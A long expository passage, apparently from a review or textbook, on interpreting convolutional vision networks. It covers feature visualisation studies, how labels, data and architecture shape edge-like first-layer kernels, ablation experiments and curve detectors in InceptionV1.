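An informative image of a unit's preferred feature should help a person predict which other images will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations or photographs.

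In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a harder test. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with a square. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces in photographs, so a visualisation that separates the two should give participants an advantage.

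| Reference images | Accuracy in the test by Borowski and colleagues | Accuracy in the test with covered squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to chance (50%) | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | About 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | About 67% |

Visualisations clearly helped in the first test, but ordinary photographs helped more. In the second test, both added only about seven percentage points to what people could guess from the covered photographs alone. This is a poor result for a method that is supposed to isolate the cause of an activation. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly in either setting where the researchers compared them. In the first test, units chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

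Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualisations were less helpful throughout, and newer or larger networks were no easier to predict than InceptionV1. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs in the questions with less extreme ones.

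These experiments provide little evidence about the classic edge and colour units. Borowski and colleagues began with the fourth layer of InceptionV1, and the 2023 study left out each network's first convolutional layer because people can inspect its kernels directly. Borowski and colleagues found fairly high accuracy in most of the layers they tested, from stripes and textures to parts of objects. People would probably also do well with Gabor filters on extreme images. Weaker activations would be harder to predict, for reasons that apply even to a very simple unit.

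### Why the top of the range can misdescribe the rest

If a unit has a map of 100×100 positions and a researcher searches 50,000 photographs, the unit produces 500 million activations. The nine strongest make up about one in every 55 million. The unit influences the network through all its activations, including many moderate ones that images of the top nine don't show.

Consider a second-layer unit that receives the horizontal-edge unit with a weight of 1 and its vertical counterpart, which responds to bright left of dark, with a weight of 0.7. These are its activations for three patches at full contrast:

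| Patch | Horizontal-edge unit | Vertical-edge unit | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Horizontal edge: rows (1,1,1), (0,0,0), (0,0,0) | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Vertical edge: rows (1,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,0,0) | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |

The first patch gives the highest possible activation and looks like a slightly tilted horizontal edge. Gradient ascent would produce this patch, and a search through photographs would find others like it, so a person would call the unit a horizontal-edge detector. But a vertical edge gives 57% of the maximum. In photographs of a forest, tree trunks produce far more vertical edges than horizontal ones, so most of the unit's activity could come from a feature that its best images don't show. Borowski and colleagues raise the same concern about features that reach, say, 70% of the maximum. The problem is worse for polysemantic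 units, which respond to several unrelated things.

In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of photographs through their models, and only 0.006% of the results reached 85% of the response to a neuron's best image. For most neurons, they found no more than 20 such pieces. A description based only on images that excite a neuron this strongly may therefore be accurate but cover almost nothing that the animal sees.

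Rewarding visualisations for differing from one another helps only a little, because all the images must still produce high activations. Sampling photographs from the whole range of activations would also show moderate responses, as tuning curves do.

### Visualisations that have nothing to do with photographs

A feature visualisation can activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does, and what activates a unit that strongly need not resemble what activates it at lower levels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this to build networks with deliberately misleading visualisations. In one experiment they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations. The circuit passes on the activation of one unit, such as one for feathers, when the input is a photograph, and that of a different unit, such as one for doughnuts,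 when the input is a visualisation. Gradient ascent then produces an image of a doughnut, although the altered unit responds to feathers in ordinary photographs. With such circuits on all units in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The researchers' second trick, which needed no circuit for telling the images apart, was to add an extra component to each unit in one layer of a ResNet. The component's threshold was so high that no photograph could activate it. Gradient ascent raises the activation past that threshold, and the extra component then determines the picture. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

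InceptionV1 had probably not been tampered with before the 2020 survey, but Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks. They found that visualisations and photographs activate largely different units as they pass through the layers. If a visualisation of a cat unit showed what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate much the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

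Visualisations are reliable for first-layer units such as Gabor filters and colour-contrast units. Each of these units calculates a single weighted sum directly from the pixels, so no earlier units could treat a photograph and a visualisation differently. The same kernel determines both the visualisation and every response to a photograph, so nobody could change one without changing the other. However, the visualisation adds little to a printed kernel. It would be much more useful for the line and boundary units in later layers, but its reliability there is in doubt.

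## What training data, labels and architecture contribute

Kernels with stripes or colour contrasts appear in nearly every network that researchers have trained to recognise objects in photographs. The photographs, the labels, the architecture and the training procedure all shape a kernel, and any of them could be responsible for these patterns. Labels, for example, might favour edge detectors because edges form the outlines of objects. To separate these effects, researchers have removed or scrambled the labels, rotated the photographs, and narrowed an early layer while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

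### Edge-like filters without labels

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding, a method that learns from patches of photographs without any labels. It describes each patch x as a weighted sum of patterns φₖ and looks for the patterns that minimise

E = Σ (x − Σₖ aₖφₖ)² + β Σₖ |aₖ|

The first part of E is the squared difference between the patch and its description, summed over the pixels. The second part is a penalty on the coefficients aₖ, which give the amount of each pattern in the description, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, the simplest being the absolute value. For each patch, the method finds the best coefficients and then shifts the patterns slightly to lower E further. It also holds the overall size of the patterns steady, because larger patterns would allow smaller coefficients without making the description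 simpler.

The penalty favours descriptions that use few patterns. For example, a 3×3 patch with a horizontal edge might have a top row 0.5 brighter than mid-grey and a bottom row 0.5 darker. Describing it with single-pixel patterns takes six coefficients of size 0.5, so the penalty is 3β. If one of the patterns is the horizontal-edge kernel, scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1, a single coefficient of 1.22 is enough and the penalty is 1.22β. Single-pixel patterns would give a lower penalty for a lone bright pixel, but photographs contain far more edges than lone bright pixels. The resulting patterns are also short, because the edges in photographs often are. Describing a short edge with stripes that cross the whole patch would take several sets of stripes that cancel out everywhere else.

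Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result in 1997 with independent component analysis. In their version, each unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the patch, which gives an output yₖ. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly their combinations spread over all possible values:

H(y) = Σₖ H(yₖ) − I(y)

H(yₖ) is the entropy of one output, and I(y) is the information that the outputs share. The best weights therefore make each output vary widely while sharing as little information as possible with the others. Single pixels do badly by this standard because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Filters that each mix many independent causes also do badly. Their weighted sums roughly follow a bell curve, whereas an edge filter's weighted sum is near zero for most patches and large for a few. The S-shaped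 function suits the edge filter's distribution, so training produces edge filters.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, list both methods among the learning systems that develop oriented receptive fields. They also describe a 2015 study in which Wang and colleagues applied a form of independent component analysis to natural images. The resulting filters were oriented edges that contrasted dark with light, yellow with blue, or red with green, so learning colour contrasts does not require labels either. *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System* reports Gabor-like receptive fields in the lower layers of a model with another label-free objective.

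None of these methods has any information about what the photographs show, so edge filters alone aren't evidence that a system has learned about objects. But the methods' objectives do favour some solutions over others. Sparse coding penalises descriptions that use many patterns, and the S-shaped function in Bell and Sejnowski's method favours outputs that are usually near zero. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* treats efficiency and sparsity as separate principles that can each be written as an optimisation problem, and describes some fundamental tensions among such principles. A network that learns to classify images minimises its classification error instead, so it might develop edge filters for a different reason.

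Training on labels can also produce orientation-selective units when the task has little to do with edges. In 1988, Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to judge the curvature of simple surfaces in computer-generated images and, as Harris and colleagues note, found units selective for orientation. Someone who saw only those units would probably call them line or edge detectors.

### Comparing first layers by their energy

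In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss examine whether the first layers of ordinary classification networks depend on the labels. Their measure of similarity starts with a principal component analysis of image patches, which finds the pattern u₁ along which the patches vary most, then the pattern u₂ that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours have 27 such patterns, or components. In photographs, the first components are broad changes of brightness and the last ones are fine stripes and speckle.

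The energy profile of a layer with K kernels gives the typical size of the kernels' response to each component:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

If e is large for the first components and small for the last, the layer is sensitive mainly to coarse patterns. Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by the correlation between their profiles, which is 1 when the profiles have the same shape. The table below gives their results for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They trained it on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on CelebA (photographs of faces).

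| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer kernels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained weights and initial weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained profiles peak at intermediate stripe widths. The initial profile is nearly flat, because random kernels respond about equally to every component. The near-zero correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that training altered the layer, since they depend mostly on random bumps in the initial profile. The change from a flat profile to a peaked one is better evidence.

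The comparison with random labels is the most informative. Each photograph keeps its random label throughout training, so a large network can memorise the labels, but the photographs in a "class" have nothing in common. Knowing what dogs or trucks look like does not help with this task, yet the profile is almost the same as with true labels. Chowers and Weiss use this result to reject an earlier suggestion that the first layer of such a network stays close to its random starting weights.

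Training VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random initial weights hardly changed their performance, and in the deeper networks the difference almost vanished. The later layers evidently compensate for the random kernels. High accuracy on this task therefore does not require sensitivity to intermediate stripe widths, even though ordinary training reliably produces it.

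This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, in which accuracy dropped quickly when they left the early layers random. Kernel size may explain the difference. VGG's first layer calculates 64 weighted sums from the 27 numbers in each image patch, and 64 random sums are normally enough to recover all 27, at least before ReLU. AlexNet, which resembles Yosinski's network, calculates 96 sums from 363 numbers, so a random first layer necessarily discards most of the patch. Training can then improve accuracy considerably by changing what the layer keeps. The result for frozen layers may therefore apply only to networks with small first-layer kernels.

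### Why gradient descent favours intermediate stripes

To explain the consistent profile, Chowers and Weiss analyse a much simpler network. It has one layer of kernels and no ReLU, and its output is the average of all the weighted sums over the image. Under their assumptions, the energy profile after t steps of gradient descent, apart from a small remainder left by the initial weights, is

eᵢ = c · (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

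Here λᵢ is the typical strength of component i in the training patches, η is the step size, and c gathers all the constants. The labels do not appear in the formula. Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels have no real correlation with any single component, and they confirm this for CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. A finite set of images still contains small accidental correlations, which are larger for stronger components, and gradient descent fits the kernels to them.

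The formula combines two opposing effects. Training adjusts the kernels quickly to strong components and slowly to weak ones, so coarse patterns dominate at first. But the strong components need only small weights in the end, because they already produce large responses. With c = 1 and η = 0.005, the formula gives these values for three components:

| Component | Strength λ | e after 1 step | e after 50 steps | e in the limit |
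|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 3 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

After 50 steps the intermediate component has the largest value, which matches the peak in real networks. In the limit, e = 1/λ for every component, so the layer amplifies patterns that are weak in the photographs and responds equally strongly to coarse and fine ones. This is called whitening. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike because coarse patterns are so strong, but after whitening the layer's responses at neighbouring positions are no longer correlated. Training normally stops earlier, when the layer has whitened only the stronger components.

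Real networks approximately whiten their input. In the photographs, the correlation between pixels ten positions apart is above 0.5, and a random first layer hardly changes it. A trained first layer reduces it to around 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero. The formula's correlation with measured profiles is 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for ImageNet, compared with 0.1 for random initial weights. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that best fits each network, so these correlations partly reflect the fitting, but adjusting one number can't make the formula fit every profile well.

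Two further experiments by Chowers and Weiss support the explanation. In one, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images according to how much of a particular component each contained, so that the labels correlated with the patches. For the 15th component, the similarity between networks trained with true and random labels then fell to about zero. In the other, they kept the labels and strengthened one component in every patch, and the profile changed as the formula predicts. Labels can therefore affect the first layer if they depend on simple properties of patches, but the names of everyday objects hardly depend on such properties.

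### The profile does not determine the shapes

Two networks can have a profile correlation of 0.99 even if their kernels look different. The energy profile stays the same under any rotation of the set of kernels, which replaces each kernel with a mixture of all of them, using weights that preserve the total energy at every component. Very different sets of kernels can therefore whiten patches equally well. One such set consists of the principal components, each divided by its strength, and many of these are stripes across the whole kernel. A second set has a centre-surround kernel for every pixel. A third mixes the first set at random and looks like noise. All three have the same energy profile, so the measure cannot distinguish edge-shaped kernels from the others.

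Chowers and Weiss print the first-layer kernels of several networks trained on ImageNet, and these look alike. But their comparison of true and random labels relies on the profile of sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns. It shows that random labels lead to the same profile, but not that they lead to edge detectors. Their simple network can't show this either, because all its kernels receive the same update at every step. Training therefore adds one shared pattern to all of them, and could not produce a layer in which some kernels match horizontal edges and others match vertical ones.

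In independent component analysis of whitened image patches, the only remaining choice is the rotation, and the rotation that makes the outputs most independent yields edge filters. Whitening depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while the choice of edges depends on more complex regularities in photographs. Training a classification network could also be sensitive to those regularities, because the network has ReLU and many further layers. Chowers and Weiss explain why first layers favour certain stripe widths, but their theory does not explain why the kernels are shaped like edges.

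### Training on rotated photographs

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, because of horizons, tree trunks and buildings. People and many animals also distinguish small changes of orientation best near horizontal and vertical. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether a network acquires this bias from its training photographs. The bias might instead come from the square pixel grid, regardless of the training images.

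Researchers trained twelve VGG-16 networks on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, four with the photographs upright, four with them rotated by 22.5° and four with them rotated by 45°. A round mask faded each photograph into grey so that its straight borders would not reveal the rotation. They also left out the usual random mirroring, which would have mixed up the orientations. For testing, they filtered other photographs so that each contained a single orientation, with 48 images for every degree from 0 to 179.

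Henderson and Serences fitted a smooth curve to each unit's responses to find its preferred orientation. (They count every position of a kernel as a separate unit.) They also measured how well each layer distinguishes neighbouring orientations. For one unit, this quantity, the Fisher information, is

F(θ) = (slope of the tuning curve at θ)² / (variance of the responses at θ)

A unit contributes most where its activation changes quickly. The earlier tuning curve for the 3×3 horizontal-edge kernel shows why this is not at its preferred orientation. Turning the patch from 0° to 5° changes the activation only from 1.20 to 1.195, while turning it from 60° to 65° changes it from 0.60 to 0.51. Adding up F over all units gives a value for the layer. To express the bias, Henderson and Serences compared the information near horizontal and vertical with the information at a baseline in between:

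bias = (F near horizontal and vertical − F at baseline) / (sum of the two)

If the layer has three times as much information near horizontal and vertical as at the baseline, the bias is 0.5.

In a VGG-16 pretrained on ordinary photographs, the bias toward horizontal and vertical was close to zero in the first four layers. From the fifth layer on, it was significantly higher than in untrained networks, and it grew with depth. Many units in the deeper layers preferred horizontal or vertical, and these units tended to have the narrowest tuning. The networks that Henderson and Serences trained on rotated photographs had correspondingly rotated biases. They distinguished orientations best near the ones most common in their training images, and had an excess of narrowly tuned units that preferred those orientations.

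So the bias comes mainly from the photographs. The pixel grid contributes a little, since untrained networks had a weak bias towards horizontal and vertical in their last layers, but the trained network's bias was more than five times as large in the deepest layer. The experiment provides less evidence about first-layer kernels. In the ordinary VGG-16, the first layer's preferred orientations peaked at seemingly random angles, which is not surprising with only 64 kernels of 3×3 pixels. Henderson and Serences caution that the increase in bias with depth may depend partly on their test images. All their networks also learned from correctly labelled objects, so the experiment shows that photographs determine which orientations are most common among units, but it doesn't show whether oriented units need labels.

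### Narrowing an early layer

The same photographs and labels can produce different receptive fields if the architecture changes. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (2019), Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues asked why cells in the retina have centre-surround receptive fields while most cells in the visual cortex prefer one orientation. They suspected that the difference arises from a bottleneck in the optic nerve, which connects the retina to the cortex through relatively few fibres.

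Lindsey and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with ten repetitions for each design. The first layer had 32 channels, the second had between 1 and 32, and up to four further convolutional layers had 32 each. All kernels were 9×9. They visualised a unit's receptive field by calculating the gradient of its activation for a blank image.

| Channels in the second layer | Receptive fields in the second layer | Receptive fields in the third layer |
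|---|---|---|
| 32 | Mostly oriented | None centre-surround |
| 4, 2 or 1 | Centre-surround | Mostly oriented |

From the fourth layer on, the receptive fields were complex in both cases, neither clearly oriented nor round. The results did not depend much on the number of layers after the narrow bottleneck layer, but with no convolutional layers after it, the receptive fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, both developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared in the next wide layer. Centre-surround fields still appeared when each position in the narrow layer could have its own kernel, so they depend on the number of values that pass through the layer, not the number of different kernels.

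A layer with very few channels may learn centre-surround filters because they respond to edges of any orientation. If a layer has only one channel and its kernel matches horizontal edges, every vertical edge gives 0 and is lost to all later layers. A 3×3 kernel with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else gives 3 for a pixel just on the bright side of a straight horizontal or vertical edge, if bright pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0. Later layers can then recover the orientation by combining neighbouring responses. Lindsey and colleagues found that oriented units typically drew on centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for cats. The single-kernel layer that Bertoni and colleagues put in front of their network also became a centre-surround filter.

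Even in Lindsey and colleagues' networks without a bottleneck, first-layer receptive fields had no well-defined structure, and oriented ones appeared only in the second layer, not in the first as is usual. The researchers do not explain why. These networks learned from photographs and performed their task, so training on photographs does not always produce edge-like kernels in the first layer.

The number of layers after the bottleneck also affected the bottleneck's output. When many layers followed, the output was almost a weighted sum of the pixels and preserved much of the image. When few or none followed, it was less linear and kept less of the image, but object classes were easier to tell apart from it. A deep network can use its later layers to extract the features that separate the classes, so its early layers may reflect the labels less than those of a shallow network.

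The objective also matters, at least in some models. In 2011 work cited by Lindsey and colleagues, Karklin and Simoncelli trained a model to encode images efficiently. It developed centre-surround fields when the images were noisy and activity was penalised, and edge detectors without the noise. Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect in their own network, but its receptive fields remained oriented at every noise level at which it could still do its task.

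### Colour opponency and the bottleneck

Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour images and trained 2,490 networks in nine settings. Following a definition from physiology, they called a unit opponent if some stimuli raised its activation above a baseline and others lowered it below that baseline, which was the unit's activation for a black image. They tested spatial opponency with striped gratings and colour opponency with uniform images in every hue.

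A unit's bias can determine whether it counts as opponent. With a bias of 0, the horizontal-edge kernel has an activation of 0 for a black image. ReLU's output can't be lower than that, so the unit isn't opponent. With a bias of 1, the activation is 1 for black, 4 for a bright-above-dark edge and 0 for the reverse, so the same kernel is spatially opponent. Harris and colleagues report that no unit in their networks was opponent before training and conclude that training creates all of the opponency. But if the untrained networks had biases of zero, the definition alone would rule out opponent units before training. The comparisons between trained networks do not have this problem.

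When the second layer was very narrow, almost all its units were opponent for both space and colour, while most units in the next layer were opponent for neither. When the second layer was wide, the unit types were spread fairly evenly over the layers of the deeper networks. Most colour-opponent units contrasted green with magenta. Units in narrow layers tended to respond to simple combinations of the red, green and blue channels, while some units in wide layers responded to particular hues, such as orange-red.

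Harris and colleagues then changed the images or the task, keeping the range of designs the same:

| Change | Effect on opponent units |
|---|---|
| Greyscale images | Spatial opponency appears much as before |
| Red, green and blue channels shuffled at random | Most colour opponency disappears, spatial opponency remains |
| Images cut into squares and rearranged | Somewhat less of both kinds, mainly in the second layer |
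| All hues shifted by 90° | Preferred hues shift to match |
| Photographs of house numbers | Spatial opponency is common, colour opponency much less so |

Shuffling an image's colour channels preserves its edges but makes colour useless as a clue to its class. Colour-opponent units therefore seem to need consistent colours in the training images. The results on house numbers suggest that the task matters too, since colour does not help to tell a 3 from an 8. But photographs of house numbers also differ in colour from photographs of animals and vehicles, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the task from that of the images. Training on house numbers with random labels would help to separate the two.

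The effect of the bottleneck was weaker for larger images. In networks trained on ImageNet photographs of 128×128 pixels, the share of opponent units rose only with the narrowest second layers, and the division between layers was only partial. These networks reached an accuracy of 5% to 20%, so they are poor models of a successful classifier. Networks trained on larger scene photographs in six classes reached 80% accuracy, but the division appeared only when the second layer had a single channel. Harris (2022), in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, found that a higher percentage of opponent units did not consistently protect networks from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer.

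### What recurrence is evidence of

Hundreds of networks have similar first layers, partly because most of them learned from photographs by gradient descent, with small kernels and dozens of first-layer channels. Their similarity is therefore not independent confirmation that recognising objects requires edge and colour detectors. The kernels may also be similar because they are useful for recognising objects, but one cannot infer this from the similarity alone.

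Edge-like filters are weak evidence that a network knows about objects, because systems without such knowledge often develop them too. Sparse coding and independent component analysis produce them without labels, and random labels produce nearly the same energy profile as true ones. Someone who sees striped and coloured kernels in an unfamiliar network can reasonably infer that it learned from something like photographs and that training changed the first layer, but can infer very little about whether it can tell a dog from a truck. Yosinski and colleagues found that first layers work almost equally well for other classes, which is consistent with this.

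The recurrence of such kernels across networks is also weak evidence that a network needs them. If it did, networks with different first layers would perform clearly worse, but on CIFAR-10 a frozen first layer of random 3×3 kernels made almost no difference. A random layer of large kernels probably does reduce performance, but random kernels are only one alternative. Lindsey and colleagues' networks classified images with centre-surround units where other networks had oriented ones, although accuracy fell as the second layer became narrower.

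## Whether the network relies on the single unit

A network can classify small photographs almost as well with a frozen first layer of random kernels, but one that has edge units may still rely on them heavily. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine a unit's outgoing connections or remove the unit and see what goes wrong.

### A bar detector that measures curvature

*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network that estimated curvature from shading. Its bar-like and edge-like units show why a unit's outgoing connections matter.

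A line kernel could help to judge curvature from shading. A horizontal pipe lit from the front is brightest along its middle and darker above and below, so a 3×3 patch of it might have rows of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. The line kernel with rows of −½, 1 and −½ gives 0.9 for this patch. A thin bright line painted on a flat grey wall can produce the same nine numbers, and therefore the same activation.

The kernel and its tuning curve don't distinguish the two cases. If the unit feeds an output for "bulges towards the viewer" with a large positive weight, its response of 0.9 counts as evidence of a curved surface. In a network that reads letters, the same unit might feed the output for "E". Lehky and Sejnowski conclude in their subtitle that neural function "arises from both receptive and projective fields". A unit's projective field is the set of units it feeds, with the weights on those connections.

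Hubel and Wiesel had only the receptive fields of their cells, whereas in an artificial network the outgoing weights can also be read. However, each first-layer unit of AlexNet has 3,200 of these weights, 25 to each of 128 second-layer units, and the meaning of each weight depends on what the second-layer unit does in turn.

### Removing one unit at a time

Ablation avoids this problem because it measures a unit's effect on the network's final output without anyone having to interpret the weights in between. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in three networks: a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they set a unit's entire map to zero and recorded how much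 worse the network performed.

They wanted to know whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. As a measure of meaning they used class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit active only for one class, for example trucks, and 0 for a unit equally active for every class.

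Selective units were no more important than the rest. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, and most of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite a unit most, may be misleading.

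For edge detectors, however, the result, if anything, suggests that they matter. Every class of photograph contains edges, so even a perfect edge detector can have low class selectivity. For example, a unit that averages 2.0 for trucks and 1.8 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.2 / 3.8, or about 0.05. The finding that less selective early units matter more is therefore what one would expect if edge units were important. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

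According to Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita (2018) found that ablating highly orientation-selective units reduces a convolutional network's accuracy more than ablating units with low orientation selectivity. This is the ablation result that bears most directly on edge and line units, and it supports the view that networks use them. However, the same difference could arise if a layer has many units that hardly ever respond to anything, because such units have no preferred orientation and are also harmless to remove.

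### Small losses overall, large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agree that class selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they argue that overall accuracy does not show most of what a unit does. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, then ablated units and recorded the accuracy for each class separately.

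One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 200 test images for each of the 365 classes, the overall loss is about 150 images out of 73,000, and these two classes account for 76 of them. Removing a waterfall unit halved accuracy for the waterfall class. More than half of the units in that layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by over ten percentage points.

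These results call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues picked out the worst-affected of 365 classes for each unit. Any change to a network flips some borderline answers, and the largest of 365 random fluctuations can be substantial. Two findings from the study are good evidence that the damage is not just chance. The classes that lose the most accuracy tend to match the photographs that excite the unit, which chance would not explain. Removing random mixtures of units, in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet18, also did less damage to individual classes than removing single units.

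A unit's attributes also help to predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to three networks and tested it on two others that differed in their random starting weights. It predicted the right class for about 38% of the units, while a random guess among the 365 classes would be right less than 1% of the time.

This is much better evidence that the network uses the unit than a drop in overall accuracy, because accuracy falls on the classes where the unit's supposed feature matters. But the approach does not work for edge units, because no class of photographs depends on horizontal edges as bedrooms depend on beds. Removing an edge unit would probably lower accuracy slightly on many classes, and removing a unit that measures roughness would have the same effect.

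### Why unchanged accuracy does not mean an unused unit

Suppose two units have nearly the same kernel, like the near-duplicates in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, and a later unit detects an edge whenever their activations add up to at least 2. At a clear edge, each unit has an activation of 3, so the total is 6. Ablating either unit leaves a total of 3, and the later unit still detects the edge. Testing each unit separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, but ablating both brings the total to 0, and the later unit no longer detects the edge.

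Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNet relies on several units in its fifth layer to recognise a class. Removing the five units most important to a class lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

Morcos and colleagues also ablated growing sets of units in random order, but in the two convolutional networks they did this only in the last three layers. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Heavy reliance on single units therefore doesn't show that a network has learned something sensible, and a network that spreads its information across many units may be better.

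The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing a unit's map with its average did more damage than replacing it with zeros. This makes sense for a unit that is usually silent. If a unit gives 3 at one position in ten and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.3. Setting the map to zero changes only a tenth of the positions, while setting it to 0.3 changes all of them, so the next layer receives a weak edge signal everywhere.

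Even a perfect ablation study would apply only to a network that has finished training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises this objection to single-unit ablation and describes an alternative, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. These networks did not need class-selective units, and in some cases learning such units had made performance worse. The corresponding test for edge detectors would be to train a network with a penalty on orientation selectivity.

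### Ten curve detectors

Researchers have examined both the behaviour and the connections of some units in detail, but these units are a few layers beyond the first edge detectors. The fifth layer of InceptionV1 has ten units that respond to curves, each with its own preferred orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study them in *Curve Detectors* because they seemed only slightly more complex than Gabor filters and because artificial curves are easy to draw. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

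Much of the work by Cammarata and colleagues concerns a single unit, number 379. Cammarata sampled more than 800 images evenly across the unit's full range of activations, then sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Curves in the right orientation activated the unit most strongly, while curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it more weakly. Curves more than 45° from the right orientation drove the unit's weighted sum well below zero.

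A strong activation reliably indicates a curve. A detector must also respond strongly and reliably to curves, and the evidence for this is weaker. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Weak and zero activations are so common that they include most of the images Cammarata would have classed as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and for the same reason they do not report what share of all curves the unit finds.

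Cammarata and colleagues prefer to weight each activation by its size, because a barely active unit hardly affects the next layer. If a unit gives 100 for one image in 1,000 and 5 for one image in 20, the rare strong responses contribute 0.1 to its average and the common weak ones 0.25. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers consider that consistent with a curve detector whose remaining output comes from noise and from faint curves that the labellers missed. A less sympathetic reader could say that nearly half of the output comes from images in which a person saw no matching curve.

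The tests with drawn curves are more convincing. Some simple drawings raised the activation of curve units as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour, brightness and filling made little difference. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and responded partially to straight edges. They also responded to angles when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. But barely visible changes in orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations, which should not happen in a detector in the strict sense. The Gabor-like units of the second layer are similarly sensitive.

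### From edges to curves, by weights

Before ReLU, a fifth-layer unit's value is a weighted sum of fourth-layer activations, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives each earlier unit's exact contribution for a given photograph. These contributions show that unit 379 responds to the curves in photographs of clocks. Many of the photographs that excite the unit most are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector.

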